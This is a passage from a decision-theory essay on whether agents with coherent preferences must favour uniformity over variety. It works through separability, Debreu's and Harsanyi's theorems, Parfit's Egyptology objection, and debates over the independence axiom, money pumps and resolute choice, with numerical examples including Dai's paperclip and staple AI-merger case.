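Moore's principle is about what is good, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences are coherent. An agent that wants variety for its own sake is wrong about what is good if value is additive, and an agent that adds up the parts may be wrong if Moore is right, but the preferences of either agent can satisfy the axioms.

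### Non-additive utilities that still favour uniformity

An agent whose utility isn't additive may still prefer uniformity to variety. *Separability* gives an example. Suppose you care only about how much pleasure you and three friends have, and you want everyone to have the same amount. You prefer levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), even though the second leaves one person better off and nobody worse off. These preferences aren't separable, and they favour uniformity for its own sake.

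An agent can also have a non-additive utility function without caring about uniformity or variety. Suppose there are a hundred places to fill, A is worth 10 and B is worth 9. Let a be the number of As and b the number of Bs, so that a + b = 100. The agent's utility is the square root of the total:

U = √(10a + 9b)

A hundred As give √1000, or about 31.62. Replacing one with a B gives √999, about 31.61. Since a larger total always has a larger square root, the agent ranks the arrangements as it would by the total itself, so it fills every place with A.

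The square root affects the agent's choices only when there is risk. A coin toss between all As and all Bs has an expected utility of ½ × √1000 + ½ × √900, or about 30.81. Fifty of each, for certain, has a utility of √950, or about 30.82. The agent therefore prefers the even split, while an agent that used the plain total would be indifferent. It prefers the certain total of 950 because it is averse to risk, though someone who saw only this choice might think it liked variety. It would give up the even split for a hundred As.

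This example also shows that an agent can rank outcomes additively without having an additive von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. The agent's preferences among arrangements that involve no risk are separable, and we can represent them by adding up the values of the places. But its preferences among lotteries don't satisfy Fishburn's condition. Uniformity needs only the additive ranking of riskless outcomes, so an agent can be multivariate risk-averse and still prefer the same thing everywhere.

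To get a mixture, the value of another A has to fall, relative to that of another B, as the As accumulate. Suppose we take the square root of each number separately:

U = 10√a + 9√b

The first A now adds 10 to utility, but the hundredth adds only about 0.5, while the first B adds 9. Replacing As with Bs therefore raises utility until one more of either would add about the same. This happens when √a / √b = 10/9, so a/b = 100/81, and a is about 55.2. In whole numbers, the best split is 55 As and 45 Bs, which gives a utility of about 134.5, compared with 100 for a hundred As.

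This function is also a sum, but it has one term for each kind of thing instead of one for each place. How much an A adds in the seventieth place depends on how many As there are elsewhere. People can have ordinary reasons for such preferences. *Separability* asks, as an exercise, why a student might not want to rate every course separately and then sign up for the top four. One reason is that the four might cover much the same material. But if the student wants a mixture of courses only to learn more, the variety is a means to something else. An agent values variety in itself only if each additional A adds less value than the last and no further purpose explains the decline.

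Even an agent that values variety in itself might want very little of it. Suppose it uses the plain total, 10a + 9b, and adds 5 if both kinds are present. A hundred As give 1,000. Ninety-nine As and one B give 999 + 5 = 1,004, and each further B in place of an A lowers the total by at least 1, so the agent most prefers the outcome with a single B.

### Mixing as a hedge

An agent may also choose a mixture because it doesn't know which thing is valuable. Suppose only one of two patterns has any value. The agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is A and a 0.4 chance that it is B. It must fill the hundred places before finding out, and its utility is the square root of the number of places that turn out to be valuable:

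EU = 0.6√a + 0.4√b

Choosing all As gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and choosing all Bs gives 4. The best split has √a / √b = 0.6/0.4, so a/b = 2.25, or about 69 As and 31 Bs, with an expected utility of about 7.21. The agent gives up its chance of a hundred valuable places to guarantee at least 31.

The agent's hedging across places depends on the square root, which gives it the kind of risk aversion that Richard described. If utility were the number of valuable places, each A would contribute 0.6 on average and each B 0.4, and the agent would choose a hundred As. With two places and even odds, AA gives the agent two valuable places or none, while AB guarantees exactly one. An additive agent would be indifferent, but the agent with the square root prefers AB, which has an expected utility of 1, compared with about 0.71 for AA.

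The expression for hedging has the same form as 10√a + 9√b. If the hedging agent thought the chances for A and B were 10/19 and 9/19, it would choose the same 55 As and 45 Bs as the agent that values variety. An observer who saw only the finished arrangement could not tell which agent had made it.

The two agents would react differently to learning more. If the hedging agent found out that A was the valuable pattern, it would fill all hundred places with A, raising its utility to 10. It would also want to find out before choosing. The agent with 10√a + 9√b isn't uncertain about anything, and would keep both kinds. But if nobody could ever discover which pattern was valuable, the hedging agent would keep its mixture too.

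## The view that reason also demands separability

An agent that chooses 55 As and 45 Bs over a hundred As satisfies all four axioms. Someone who thinks a reasonable agent would take the hundred As could reply that the axioms are only part of what reason requires. The axioms restrict how an agent treats chances, but there might be equally good reasons to evaluate days, places or people separately. An agent that is coherent in this wider sense would value an outcome as the sum of the values of its parts, and little more is needed to conclude that it would prefer the same thing everywhere.

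### From separability to a sum

By Debreu's theorem, separable preferences over three or more parts can be represented as a sum of the values of the parts. We can prove this by constructing a unit of value that is worth the same in every part. Suppose a building has three rooms, and we can improve each by small degrees. We start from a plain version of each room, written (0, 0, 0), and call some improvement to the first room one unit. Then we find the improvement to the second room that the agent considers exactly as good, so that (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 0). By separability, the agent would accept this exchange whatever the third room was like. We can measure out one unit for the third room in the same way, then a second unit for each room, and so on. The agent is then indifferent to moving a unit from one room to another.

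The agent must prefer (2, 4, 1), which totals 7, to (3, 1, 2), which totals 6. Moving one unit from the second room to the first turns (2, 4, 1) into (3, 3, 1), and moving another from the second room to the third gives (3, 2, 2). The agent is indifferent to both moves. But it prefers (3, 2, 2) to (3, 1, 2), because they differ only in the second room, where two units are better than one. The same kind of moves show that the agent prefers the larger total in every other comparison, and we can make the measurements as exact as we like by using smaller units.

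Separability is a much weaker condition with only two rooms, because there is no third room whose contents could affect the exchange rate between them. For example, an agent could value levels x and y at x + y + min(x, y). Its preferences are separable because it always prefers more in each room, but no method of scoring each room separately and adding the scores reproduces its ranking.

Debreu took a more geometrical approach in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, using a result about three families of parallel straight lines in a plane. He also used this result to study preferences over lotteries, so the two sums are closely related mathematically even though they rest on different assumptions.

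In 1968 the economist William Gorman showed that if certain groups of parts are separable, others must be too. Suppose two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other. Then, under some technical conditions, the parts they share are also separable, as are the two groups combined, what remains of each without the other, and those two remainders together. In the three-room building, we therefore only need to check rooms 1 and 2 as a pair and rooms 2 and 3 as a pair. If both pairs are separable, so is every other group of rooms, which means the agent can rank the options for rooms 1 and 3 without looking at room 2.

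If the agent also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, its utility function puts certain outcomes in the same order as the sum does. It must therefore have the form

u = f(V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ))

where f is an increasing function. The square root of 10a + 9b was one example. As in that case, f affects the agent's choices among gambles but not which arrangement it likes best.

The same contents might still score differently in different rooms. But if the agent is always indifferent to swapping the contents of two rooms, we can use the same scoring function for every room. If there is a single best option and enough of it for every room, the agent will prefer to put it in all of them.

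This argument assumes separability, and the theorem gives no reason to accept it. An agent that values variety doesn't have separable preferences. Separability also doesn't look like a requirement of reason for ordinary goods. Someone may prefer a car to a bicycle if they have a full tank of petrol, but prefer the bicycle if they can't get petrol. To show that the agent that values variety is mistaken, we would have to derive separability from something it already accepts or could hardly deny.

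### Better in any row or column

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2024), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, come close to doing this. They consider an agent that ranks tables of payments. Each row of a table is a state, meaning one way that some uncertainty could turn out, and each column is a time. The cell where they meet holds the amount of money that the agent receives in that state at that time. A row is therefore a stream of payments, and a column is a gamble that pays out at a single time. They assume the following:

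- The agent's ranking of tables is complete and transitive.
- The ranking is continuous, so that tiny changes in the payments never produce sudden jumps.
- More money in any cell makes the table better.
- Replacing the stream in any row with a stream that the agent prefers makes the table better, and replacing it with an equally good one makes no difference.
- The same holds for replacing the gamble in any column.

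Li and colleagues prove that an agent meets these conditions if and only if it maximizes discounted expected utility. With two states and two times, this means that it ranks tables by

p₁[d₁U(x₁₁) + d₂U(x₁₂)] + p₂[d₁U(x₂₁) + d₂U(x₂₂)]

where x₁₂ is the payment in state 1 at time 2, p₁ and p₂ are probabilities, and d₁ and d₂ are the weights that the agent gives to the two times. The formula contains both a sum over chances and a sum over times. Yet neither the independence axiom nor separability over every group of times is on the list, and even the probabilities come out of the proof. Having set out the "unobjectionable" axioms, the paper opens a subsection for the objectionable ones and has nothing to put in it.

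Gorman's result explains how such mild conditions can do so much. Label the cells of a small table:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | a | b |
| Tails | c | d |

The row condition makes the top row, a and b, separable from the rest. The column condition does the same for the left column, a and c. These two groups overlap in a, so b and c must also be separable as a pair, although they share neither a row nor a column. The same argument, applied to the other rows and columns, covers every group of cells. There are four cells, so Debreu's theorem applies and the value of the table is a sum of one score per cell.

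The rest of the formula follows because the agent ranks gambles the same way for both days and streams the same way for heads and tails. Since both columns reflect one ranking of gambles, the scores in the second must be a fixed multiple of those in the first. The rows must be multiples of each other for the same reason. Each cell's score is then the product of a probability, a weight for the day, and a common function U.

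The economist André Nataf had essentially proved the central step in 1948, in work on production. In his table, the rows were producers and the columns were inputs. Economists could start by combining each input across all the producers, or by working out what each producer made. Nataf found that the two methods give the same answer only if there are no interactions anywhere in the table.

An agent can easily violate separability by accident. Suppose an agent adds up the money it receives on two days, but is pessimistic about coin tosses, giving a weight of 0.6 to the worse of the two totals and 0.4 to the better one. On day 2 it will receive 2 if the coin lands tails. For day 1, it can choose to receive 1 on heads or 1 on tails. Choosing heads gives totals of 1 and 2, worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Choosing tails gives totals of 0 and 3, worth 1.2, so the agent chooses heads. But if day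 2 pays on heads instead, the same calculation makes it choose tails. Its preference about day 1 depends on day 2, even though it values streams of payments by adding up the days.

Li and colleagues conclude that an agent that meets the first three conditions but departs from the sum in any way must break the row condition or the column condition.

The agent that likes to vary its lunches breaks the column condition. Suppose that on day 1 it eats A if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, and that it can choose between two gambles for day 2 that depend on the same toss:

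| | Day 1 | Day 2, first gamble | Day 2, second gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | A | B |
| Tails | B | B | A |

Taken alone, the two gambles for day 2 are equally good, because each gives an even chance of A or B and the agent likes the two foods equally. By the column condition, replacing one gamble with the other should make no difference. But the first gamble guarantees the same food on both days, with a utility of 2, and the second guarantees different foods, with a utility of 3. The agent therefore violates the column condition. It still satisfies the row condition, since a better pair of lunches on heads, or on tails, always makes the whole lottery better.

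An agent can break the column condition without caring about variety. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the total it receives over two days, and day 1 pays 4 if the coin lands heads. If day 2 also pays 4 on heads, the expected utility is ½ × √8, or about 1.41. If day 2 pays 4 on tails instead, the total is 4 either way and the utility is 2. The two day 2 gambles would be equally good if day 1 paid nothing either way, so this agent breaks the condition too. But when outcomes are certain, it ranks them by their total alone. A defender of uniformity could give up the column condition for gambles and insist on separability only for outcomes that are certain, but that is the assumption the table was supposed to support.

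The column condition also assumes more than it seems to. Which gamble is better for day 2 depends on the agent's tastes, whereas which of two sums of money is larger does not. Li and colleagues point out that preferences over whole rows or columns are subjective and easily affected by other circumstances, which makes these conditions debatable. They rank gambles by what the agent prefers when it receives nothing at any other time. The column condition then requires the agent to keep that ranking when it does receive something at other times, but an agent that cares how outcomes on different days combine has no reason to do so.

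In a later version of the paper, Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026) suggest how to choose which condition to drop when one must be dropped. Other things being equal, they find separability most plausible for known chances, then for chances whose probabilities are unknown, then for people, and least plausible for times. Mutually exclusive events cannot interact physically, which is the argument that persuaded Samuelson. Interactions are also less likely between people in different places than between different times in one person's life. The ranking is informal, and they allow that other considerations can override it. But for a table of chances against times, it favours keeping the row condition and dropping the column condition, as the lunch agent does.

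### Harsanyi's sum over people

People rank above times on that list, and the best-known argument for a sum concerns people. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a benevolent planner who ranks lotteries over what happens to a whole society and has no personal stake in the result. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the planner's do too. He connected them with the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner, and if someone prefers one lottery and nobody prefers the other, the planner prefers it as well. It follows that the planner maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities:

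W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

A proof for two people, Ann and Ben, needs only a few lines if we assume that outcomes with all the necessary combinations of utilities are available. Choose the zero points so that some outcome gives Ann, Ben and the planner a utility of 0. By the Pareto principle, the planner is indifferent between any two outcomes that are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben. We can therefore write W(a, b) for the planner's utility when Ann's is a and Ben's is b. Now compare these lotteries:

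- an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b)

Ann's expected utility is a/2 in both, and Ben's is b/2 in both. Neither of them has a preference, so the planner must be indifferent too. Doubling both of the planner's expected utilities gives:

W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b)

The planner's utility is now a sum of one term for Ann and one for Ben, and each term is a fixed weight times that person's utility. To see why, suppose a lottery gives (a, 0) with probability k and (0, 0) otherwise. Ann's expected utility is ka and Ben's is 0. Both are indifferent between this lottery and the certain outcome (ka, 0), so the planner is too, and W(ka, 0) = k × W(a, 0). Ann's term is therefore w₁a for some weight w₁, and by the same reasoning Ben's is w₂b.

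The proof compares the same kind of lotteries as the proof of Fishburn's theorem, but with an important difference. Fishburn had to assume that the agent doesn't care how the parts go together. Harsanyi gets this from Ann and Ben. Each of them cares only about their own chances, so nobody in the society minds how Ann's result is paired with Ben's. (Some critics think that fairness gives the planner a reason to mind anyway.)

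Li and colleagues treat Harsanyi's theorem as a special case of theirs, with people in the columns instead of times. The Pareto principle is the column condition, and the planner's expected utility provides the row condition. They can also weaken Harsanyi's assumption that the planner maximizes expected utility. When the states are equally likely, the planner only needs to treat them alike and satisfy the row condition, ordering and continuity. But they must assume continuity in what people receive, an assumption Harsanyi didn't need.

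The sum favours uniform lives under some further assumptions. Suppose each person cares only about their own life, everyone has the same utility function, and the planner weights everyone equally. If resources are interchangeable and one kind of life is best, the planner will want everyone to live that life. That life could still be full of variety, because Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require a person's utility to be a sum over days.

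If people care about more than their own lives, the sum of their utilities can favour variety between people too. Two neighbours might each assign 10 to having a library at home and 9 to having a workshop, and add 3 if their houses are different, because they like to visit each other. Two libraries give 10 + 10 = 20, while one of each gives 13 + 12 = 25. The planner adds up the neighbours' utilities as Harsanyi requires and still chooses the mixture, because each neighbour's utility depends on both houses.

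### Why days and places are different

One could try to apply Harsanyi's argument to days instead of people. On this version, if two lotteries were equally good for Monday and equally good for Tuesday, the agent should be indifferent between them, and its utility would be a sum over days.

But Monday can't be indifferent between gambles, because days and places have no preferences. Ann can like or dislike her chances, and a planner who ignored her preferences would be ignoring a person. The only preferences about Monday's lunch belong to whoever will eat it or otherwise cares about it, and that person may well care how it goes with Tuesday's. The agent in the lunch example does care how the results are paired, while nobody in Harsanyi's society does.

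One could try to supply the missing standpoints by treating a person on different days as different people. Perhaps each day's self has its own preferences, and the whole life should respect them all. This might be sensible for some choices, such as whether to leave an unpleasant task to one's older self, but it doesn't guarantee that days are separable. Tuesday's self may want to eat something different from what Monday's self ate. If the selves care about more than their own day, adding up their utilities can favour variety, as it did for the neighbours. Stipulating that each self cares only about its own day would assume the separability that the argument was meant to establish.

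Empty rooms, paperclips, titanium cubes and uninhabited galaxies are an even harder case for the argument, because they involve no one whose preferences we could consult. Rooms have no welfare, so an agent that wants a hundred different rooms doesn't make any of them worse off.

The argument has more force when the parts are people or other beings with their own preferences, as when an agent decides what kinds of minds should exist. Harsanyi's planner chooses for a fixed group of people, so a choice about who will exist also requires a way to compare different populations. Even here, the Pareto principle is a claim about how one agent's preferences should respond to everyone else's. Suppose all the inhabitants of a world are indifferent between two arrangements, and an outside agent violates the Pareto principle by preferring the more varied one. This may be wrong, for much the same reason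 that ignoring what people want is wrong in other matters, but the agent's own preferences can still be complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up individual utilities for those who already accept that the planner should respond to the preferences of the people affected, but an agent can be coherent without accepting that.

### The ancient Egyptians

Another argument for separability starts from people our choices can't affect. The philosopher Derek Parfit used ancient Egypt as an example when he criticized the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average quality of life across everyone who ever lives.

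Suppose that nine people lived long ago and that a couple could now have a child whose life would be at level 50. The child would raise the average from 40 to 41 if the nine lives were at level 40, but lower it from 60 to 59 if they were at level 60. On the average view, whether it would be good to have the child therefore depends on how well the ancients lived, even though nothing about the child or anyone else alive today differs between the two cases. The couple would have a reason to study Egyptology before deciding, which Parfit found absurd. He made the same objection about the far future. If people thousands of years from now will have extremely good lives, the average view is more likely to count against having a child today.

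The example suggests a general principle that lives we cannot affect should not change how we rank our options for the lives we can affect. Any group of lives might be the one we cannot affect, so the principle implies that each group is separable from the rest. Debreu's theorem then implies that a sum can represent the ranking, provided that the set of lives is fixed and has at least three members, and that the technical conditions hold.

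An agent that values variety faces a similar difficulty. Suppose it assigns 10 to every library that ever exists, 9 to every workshop, and another 5 if the world contains both. Ninety-nine rooms already exist in a buried city, and the agent is about to furnish one more. If all the buried rooms are libraries, a library would add 10 and a workshop 9 + 5 = 14. If the city has both kinds, a library would add 10 and a workshop 9. The better choice depends on what the buried rooms are, so the agent has a reason to hire an archaeologist before it furnishes the new room, even though nobody from the city will ever see it.

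Parfit's example counts strongly against averages, but he did not conclude that we should add up everyone's well-being. Doing so implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. He considered the alternative that additional lives within a period matter less and less. If the first adds 1, the next ½, then ¼ and so on, the total never exceeds 2. The value of a new life then depends on how many others there are, so lives are no longer separable. Parfit took this idea seriously as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though he found that a theory with such a limit led to a different implausible conclusion.

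An average view can also leave out the Egyptians. Grill (2023) defends a time-sensitive version, which values high average well-being at each future time. The ancient Egyptians won't be alive at any of those times, so their quality of life doesn't count. Grill observes that many people don't think the number of future people is important, as long as there are enough of them for rich and varied experiences and the population continues. Because this view averages over everyone alive at a given time, distant strangers can still affect whether it is good to have a child. It therefore avoids Parfit's example without accepting the general principle behind it.

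The principle is most convincing when something is at stake for a particular person. The child's life would be good for the child however well the Egyptians lived, and it is hard to see why their good fortune should count against it. This reason doesn't apply to days. We can't change yesterday's lunch any more than we can change ancient Egypt, yet it seems reasonable to consider that lunch when deciding what to eat today. This may be partly because a repeated dish tastes worse, but someone who wants a varied week for its own sake would still count Monday's lunch after Monday is over.

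The reason doesn't apply to places either. Someone who can save only one of two rare plants would normally want to know whether either of them grows elsewhere, even in a valley that nobody can reach. Practical motives, such as keeping a species available for research, weaken if the valley is permanently out of reach, so someone who still wants to know probably values the variety itself. Wanting the world as a whole to contain many kinds of things means caring about all of it, including the parts one can't visit.

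An agent that finds this too odd could care about variety only within each region, such as a city, a planet or a galaxy, and add up the values of the regions. It could then decide how to furnish a room without knowing about distant civilizations, but it might make every region the same.

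## The view that the independence axiom should be given up

The arguments for and against uniformity so far have all accepted the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers think these axioms are too strong. They usually reject independence, and many of their examples feature an agent that prefers a mixture of options to each of the options in it. That preference sounds a lot like valuing variety, so giving up independence might seem the natural way to defend valuing variety.

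### Tossing a coin to be fair

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem with an example about fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe a planner with one indivisible good and two people, Robbie and Bobbie, who would benefit from it equally and deserve it equally. The planner can give it to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a fair coin. Many people would toss the coin, because that gives both Robbie and Bobbie a chance.

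If the good is worth 1 whoever gets it, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the good to either person outright. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that people prefer it because chances have diminishing value, so that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. If each person's chance were worth 0.6, the toss would provide 1.2 in total, compared with 1 for giving the good outright.

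Their three-person version shows the conflict with independence. The planner can give the good to R or toss a coin between B and G, but tossing the coin slightly reduces the good's value to the winner. Because the planner cares equally about all three, the planner prefers R getting the whole good to either B or G getting the reduced good. Suppose R gets the whole good whether the coin lands heads or tails. By independence, changing the result for heads to "B gets the reduced good" makes this lottery worse, and changing the result for tails to "G gets the reduced good" makes it worse again. The planner should therefore give the good to R. A planner who tosses the coin anyway, because it spreads the chances more evenly, violates the axiom.

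In 1989 the economist Mark Machina adapted and extended the example. A parent has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to either child. After the toss, the losing child asks for another, arguing that the parent preferred a toss to simply giving the treat to the other child, which is what the parent is now about to do. If this argument were good, it would be just as good after the next toss, and nobody would ever get the treat. The obvious answer is that the child has already had a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a second toss would also make the first unfair, because a child who wins on tails and gets another try on heads has a ¾ chance overall.

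### Groups with conflicting goals

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, rejects independence for a similar reason. In his example, the agent is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and, because this plan already benefits Bob so much, to Atlanta if he doesn't. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer "California, otherwise Atlanta" to "California, otherwise Boston", which violates independence.

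Garrabrant's rule for such an agent is to work out each member's expected utility and then take the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product. Ranking options by the product itself gives the same order. His story has no numbers, but these fit it:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Product | 6 | 8 | 40 |

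With an 80% chance of California, the two plans compare as follows:

- Otherwise Atlanta: Alice expects 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, for a product of 36.08.
- Otherwise Boston: Alice expects 4 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, for a product of 33.6.

Wei Dai had found a related problem for AIs that want to combine in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utility function for staples. They could avoid a war by handing everything to a new AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. But they can't both succeed, so the new AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to be achieved. If paperclips had even a slightly better chance, it would ignore staples, and the staple AI, foreseeing this, would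 refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept a merged AI that gave each goal about an even chance. To choose that willingly, the merged AI would have to prefer the even chance to certain success for either goal, which no expected-utility maximizer does. Garrabrant's rule allows this preference, because the even chance scores ½ × ½ = ¼, while certain success for one goal scores 1 × 0 = 0.

In Dai's second example, the AIs want the same thing but have different beliefs. They find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them, and each try at the combination costs money worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so it values trying its own guess at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the cost. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, so it would value a try at only 1.35 and leave the safe alone. Dai concludes that the standard theory was made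 for individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent a group.

The paperclip and staple AIs could cooperate without creating an agent that violates independence. They could toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI with the winner's goal. The new AI would satisfy all four axioms.

### Lotteries over worlds and mixed worlds

Diamond's planner and the merged AI both prefer a lottery to each of its possible results. An agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms never does, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its results' utilities and can't be higher than the highest of them.

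But the same agent may prefer a mixed world to every uniform world. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to a building with a hundred libraries, 1 to a building with a hundred workshops, and 2 to a building with fifty of each. A coin toss between the two uniform buildings will produce one or the other, so independence requires the agent to value the toss at 1. The mixed building is a separate outcome, so its utility can be higher. The two options are easy to confuse because "half libraries and half workshops" could describe either.

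In Dai's example, the AIs prefer a coin toss between two worlds, each consisting mostly of one item, to a world split evenly between the items. If half of the universe became paperclips and half became staples, neither AI would reach 60%, and both would get nothing. Suppose instead that each AI's utility were the square root of its item's share of the universe. An ordinary merged maximizer that added the two utilities would get 1 from a universe full of either item and √½ + √½, or about 1.41, from an even split, so it would choose the mixed universe without needing a lottery.

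### The money pump for independence

The main argument against giving up independence is that an exploiter could take advantage of an agent that did. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong that argues against the axiom, considers a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond to be the best case for it. Hammond's argument has two main premises:

- Dynamic consistency: the agent follows through on the plan it made at the start.
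- Consequentialism: what the agent chooses at any point depends only on what can still happen. (This has nothing to do with the moral theory of the same name.)

Alice and Bob can't satisfy both premises. They plan to go to Atlanta if the job in California falls through. Once it has, only Atlanta and Boston are still possible, so under consequentialism they must choose as if there had never been a job in California. They would then choose Boston and break their plan. To satisfy both premises, they would have to rank Atlanta and Boston the same way whether or not California was in the lottery, as independence requires. Bradley and Stefánsson make explicit a further assumption, that the agent ranks a plan exactly as it would rank the single lottery the plan amounts to.

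In the simplest money pump, the couple start with "California, otherwise Boston". An exploiter charges them $1 to change "Boston" to "Atlanta". If the job falls through, the exploiter charges another $1 to change it back. They end up in Boston, as they would have anyway, but $2 poorer. If Bob gets the job, they have wasted $1.

This only works if they don't foresee the second trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a version for agents who do. The couple now start with "California, otherwise Atlanta", the plan they like better. The exploiter asks for $1 to go away. If they refuse and the job falls through, the exploiter will let them swap Atlanta for Boston for free. They know they would accept, since they prefer Boston to Atlanta. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with "California, otherwise Boston", and they would rather lose $1 and keep their original plan. So they pay, although they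 could have kept that plan for free by refusing both offers.

The book's argument depends on what it calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational does not depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach. This is essentially Hammond's consequentialism. It applies to alternative branches of a decision tree, not to parts of a single outcome, such as the rooms of one building.

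Machina had already questioned this premise. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his reply that consequentialism is a form of separability applied over time, and that critics of expected utility already reject separability. Someone who thinks that Bob's chance of California matters before he hears about the job has no obvious reason to agree that it stops mattering afterwards.

### Resolute choice

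A couple who kept to their plan would escape both pumps. They would refuse to pay the $1, and if the job fell through they would refuse to swap Atlanta for Boston. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in a 1990 book. A resolute agent evaluates whole plans at the start, picks the best and carries it out, even if it would choose differently starting afresh from a later point. Such an agent keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism.

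*On The Independence Axiom* relies mostly on this defence. The original post also mistakenly claimed that an agent could avoid money pumps by sophisticated choice, which means predicting its own later choices and planning around them. An agent pays $1 at the start because it foresees the swap to Boston. Elliott Thornley pointed out the mistake in the comments, and a later note acknowledges it.

*Money-Pump Arguments* examines six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all. Suppose the job has fallen through and the exploiter offers Boston. The couple could stick to Atlanta even though, all things considered, they now prefer Boston, but it seems irrational to act against one's own preferences at the moment of choice. They could have changed their preferences when they adopted the plan, and now really prefer Atlanta, but then they escape by abandoning the preferences they were supposed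 to defend. In the book's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." Adopting the plan might have made them unable to choose Boston, but people can usually abandon their plans, and a way to bind themselves would be an option the original problem doesn't include. Or they might care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but according to the book, having once decided to do something is no reason to do it now if the original reasons no longer apply.

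Garrabrant would reply that the couple's original reason still applies. They chose Atlanta to be fair to Alice, given how well Bob would do if he got the job, and they still care about that possibility after learning that it didn't happen. Garrabrant calls such an agent updateless, because it keeps choosing by the policy that looked best before it learned the result. He thinks the couple should go to Atlanta even if they never discussed what to do without the job. This avoids the pump, but it is hard on Bob. He has just missed out on California, and the couple now deny him Boston as well because of how well he would have done if he had got the job.

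The case for being resolute is stronger with Diamond's coin. Suppose the planner tosses the coin between B and G, and B wins. The planner could still give the whole good to R, which would avoid the small loss. If the planner expects to do this, there is no point in tossing the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the toss benefits both B and G by giving each a real chance, and that overriding the result would take this benefit away. The planner therefore has a reason, independent of having made a plan, to give B the good. Some of us might doubt that G, who ends up with nothing, gained anything from having had a chance. But if chances matter in this way, the planner isn't acting against its preferences when it gives B the good.

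*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) turns this into a general reply to money pumps. If an agent values some chances in their own right, showing that its choices lead to worse outcomes isn't enough to show that they are irrational. The paper argues that the case for separability also fails if the agent values chances only for the outcomes they may lead to, and concludes that rationality allows more than expected utility theory does.

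### Allais's choices and long-run growth

Resolute choice shows at most that an agent can violate independence safely. *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that it is often sensible to do so, using Allais's best-known example. In one choice, you can have €1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, you can have an 11% chance of €1 million or a 10% chance of €5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. But the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options in each choice share, which gives €1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, this shared part shouldn't affect the decision.

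The post argues that the axiom should be given up because an agent with a good chance of a large sum whatever it chooses has a safety net, and can take more risk with the rest. One commenter replied that people do the opposite in Allais's example. They play safe in the first choice, where the shared part is worth €1 million, and gamble in the second, where it is worth nothing. The post also gives a more familiar explanation, that certainty has a special value and that getting nothing is worse when you could have had a sure million. Thornley answered that the disappointment can count as part of the outcome, as with the film about Paris, so these choices needn't violate independence. To test this, another commenter proposed giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser the result. At least one reader said they would still make Allais's choices.

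The post's preferred alternative to expected utility is ergodicity economics, in which an agent maximizes the growth rate of its wealth over time. Suppose a coin toss raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average result is a gain of 5%, but one head and one tail leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of your starting wealth, so someone who staked everything repeatedly would almost certainly be ruined. As a commenter pointed out, an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would also turn down this bet, and such an agent satisfies independence. The author replied that the growth rule agrees with logarithmic utility only when gains multiply, and is risk-neutral when they add. That would make it a different rule, but an agent can avoid ruin when gains multiply without giving up the axiom.

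### Writing fairness into the outcome

Thornley's answer about disappointment also works for fairness. *On The Independence Axiom* discusses a 2012 defence of expected utility by Benja Fallenstein, who considers a parent tossing a coin to decide which child gets a car. Fallenstein argues that if the parent cares how the decision is made, the description of the outcome should include it. "Robbie gets the good after a fair toss" might have a utility of 1.2, and "Robbie gets the good because the planner picked him" a utility of 1. If the same utilities apply to Bobbie, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2, and a planner who maximizes expected utility will choose it.

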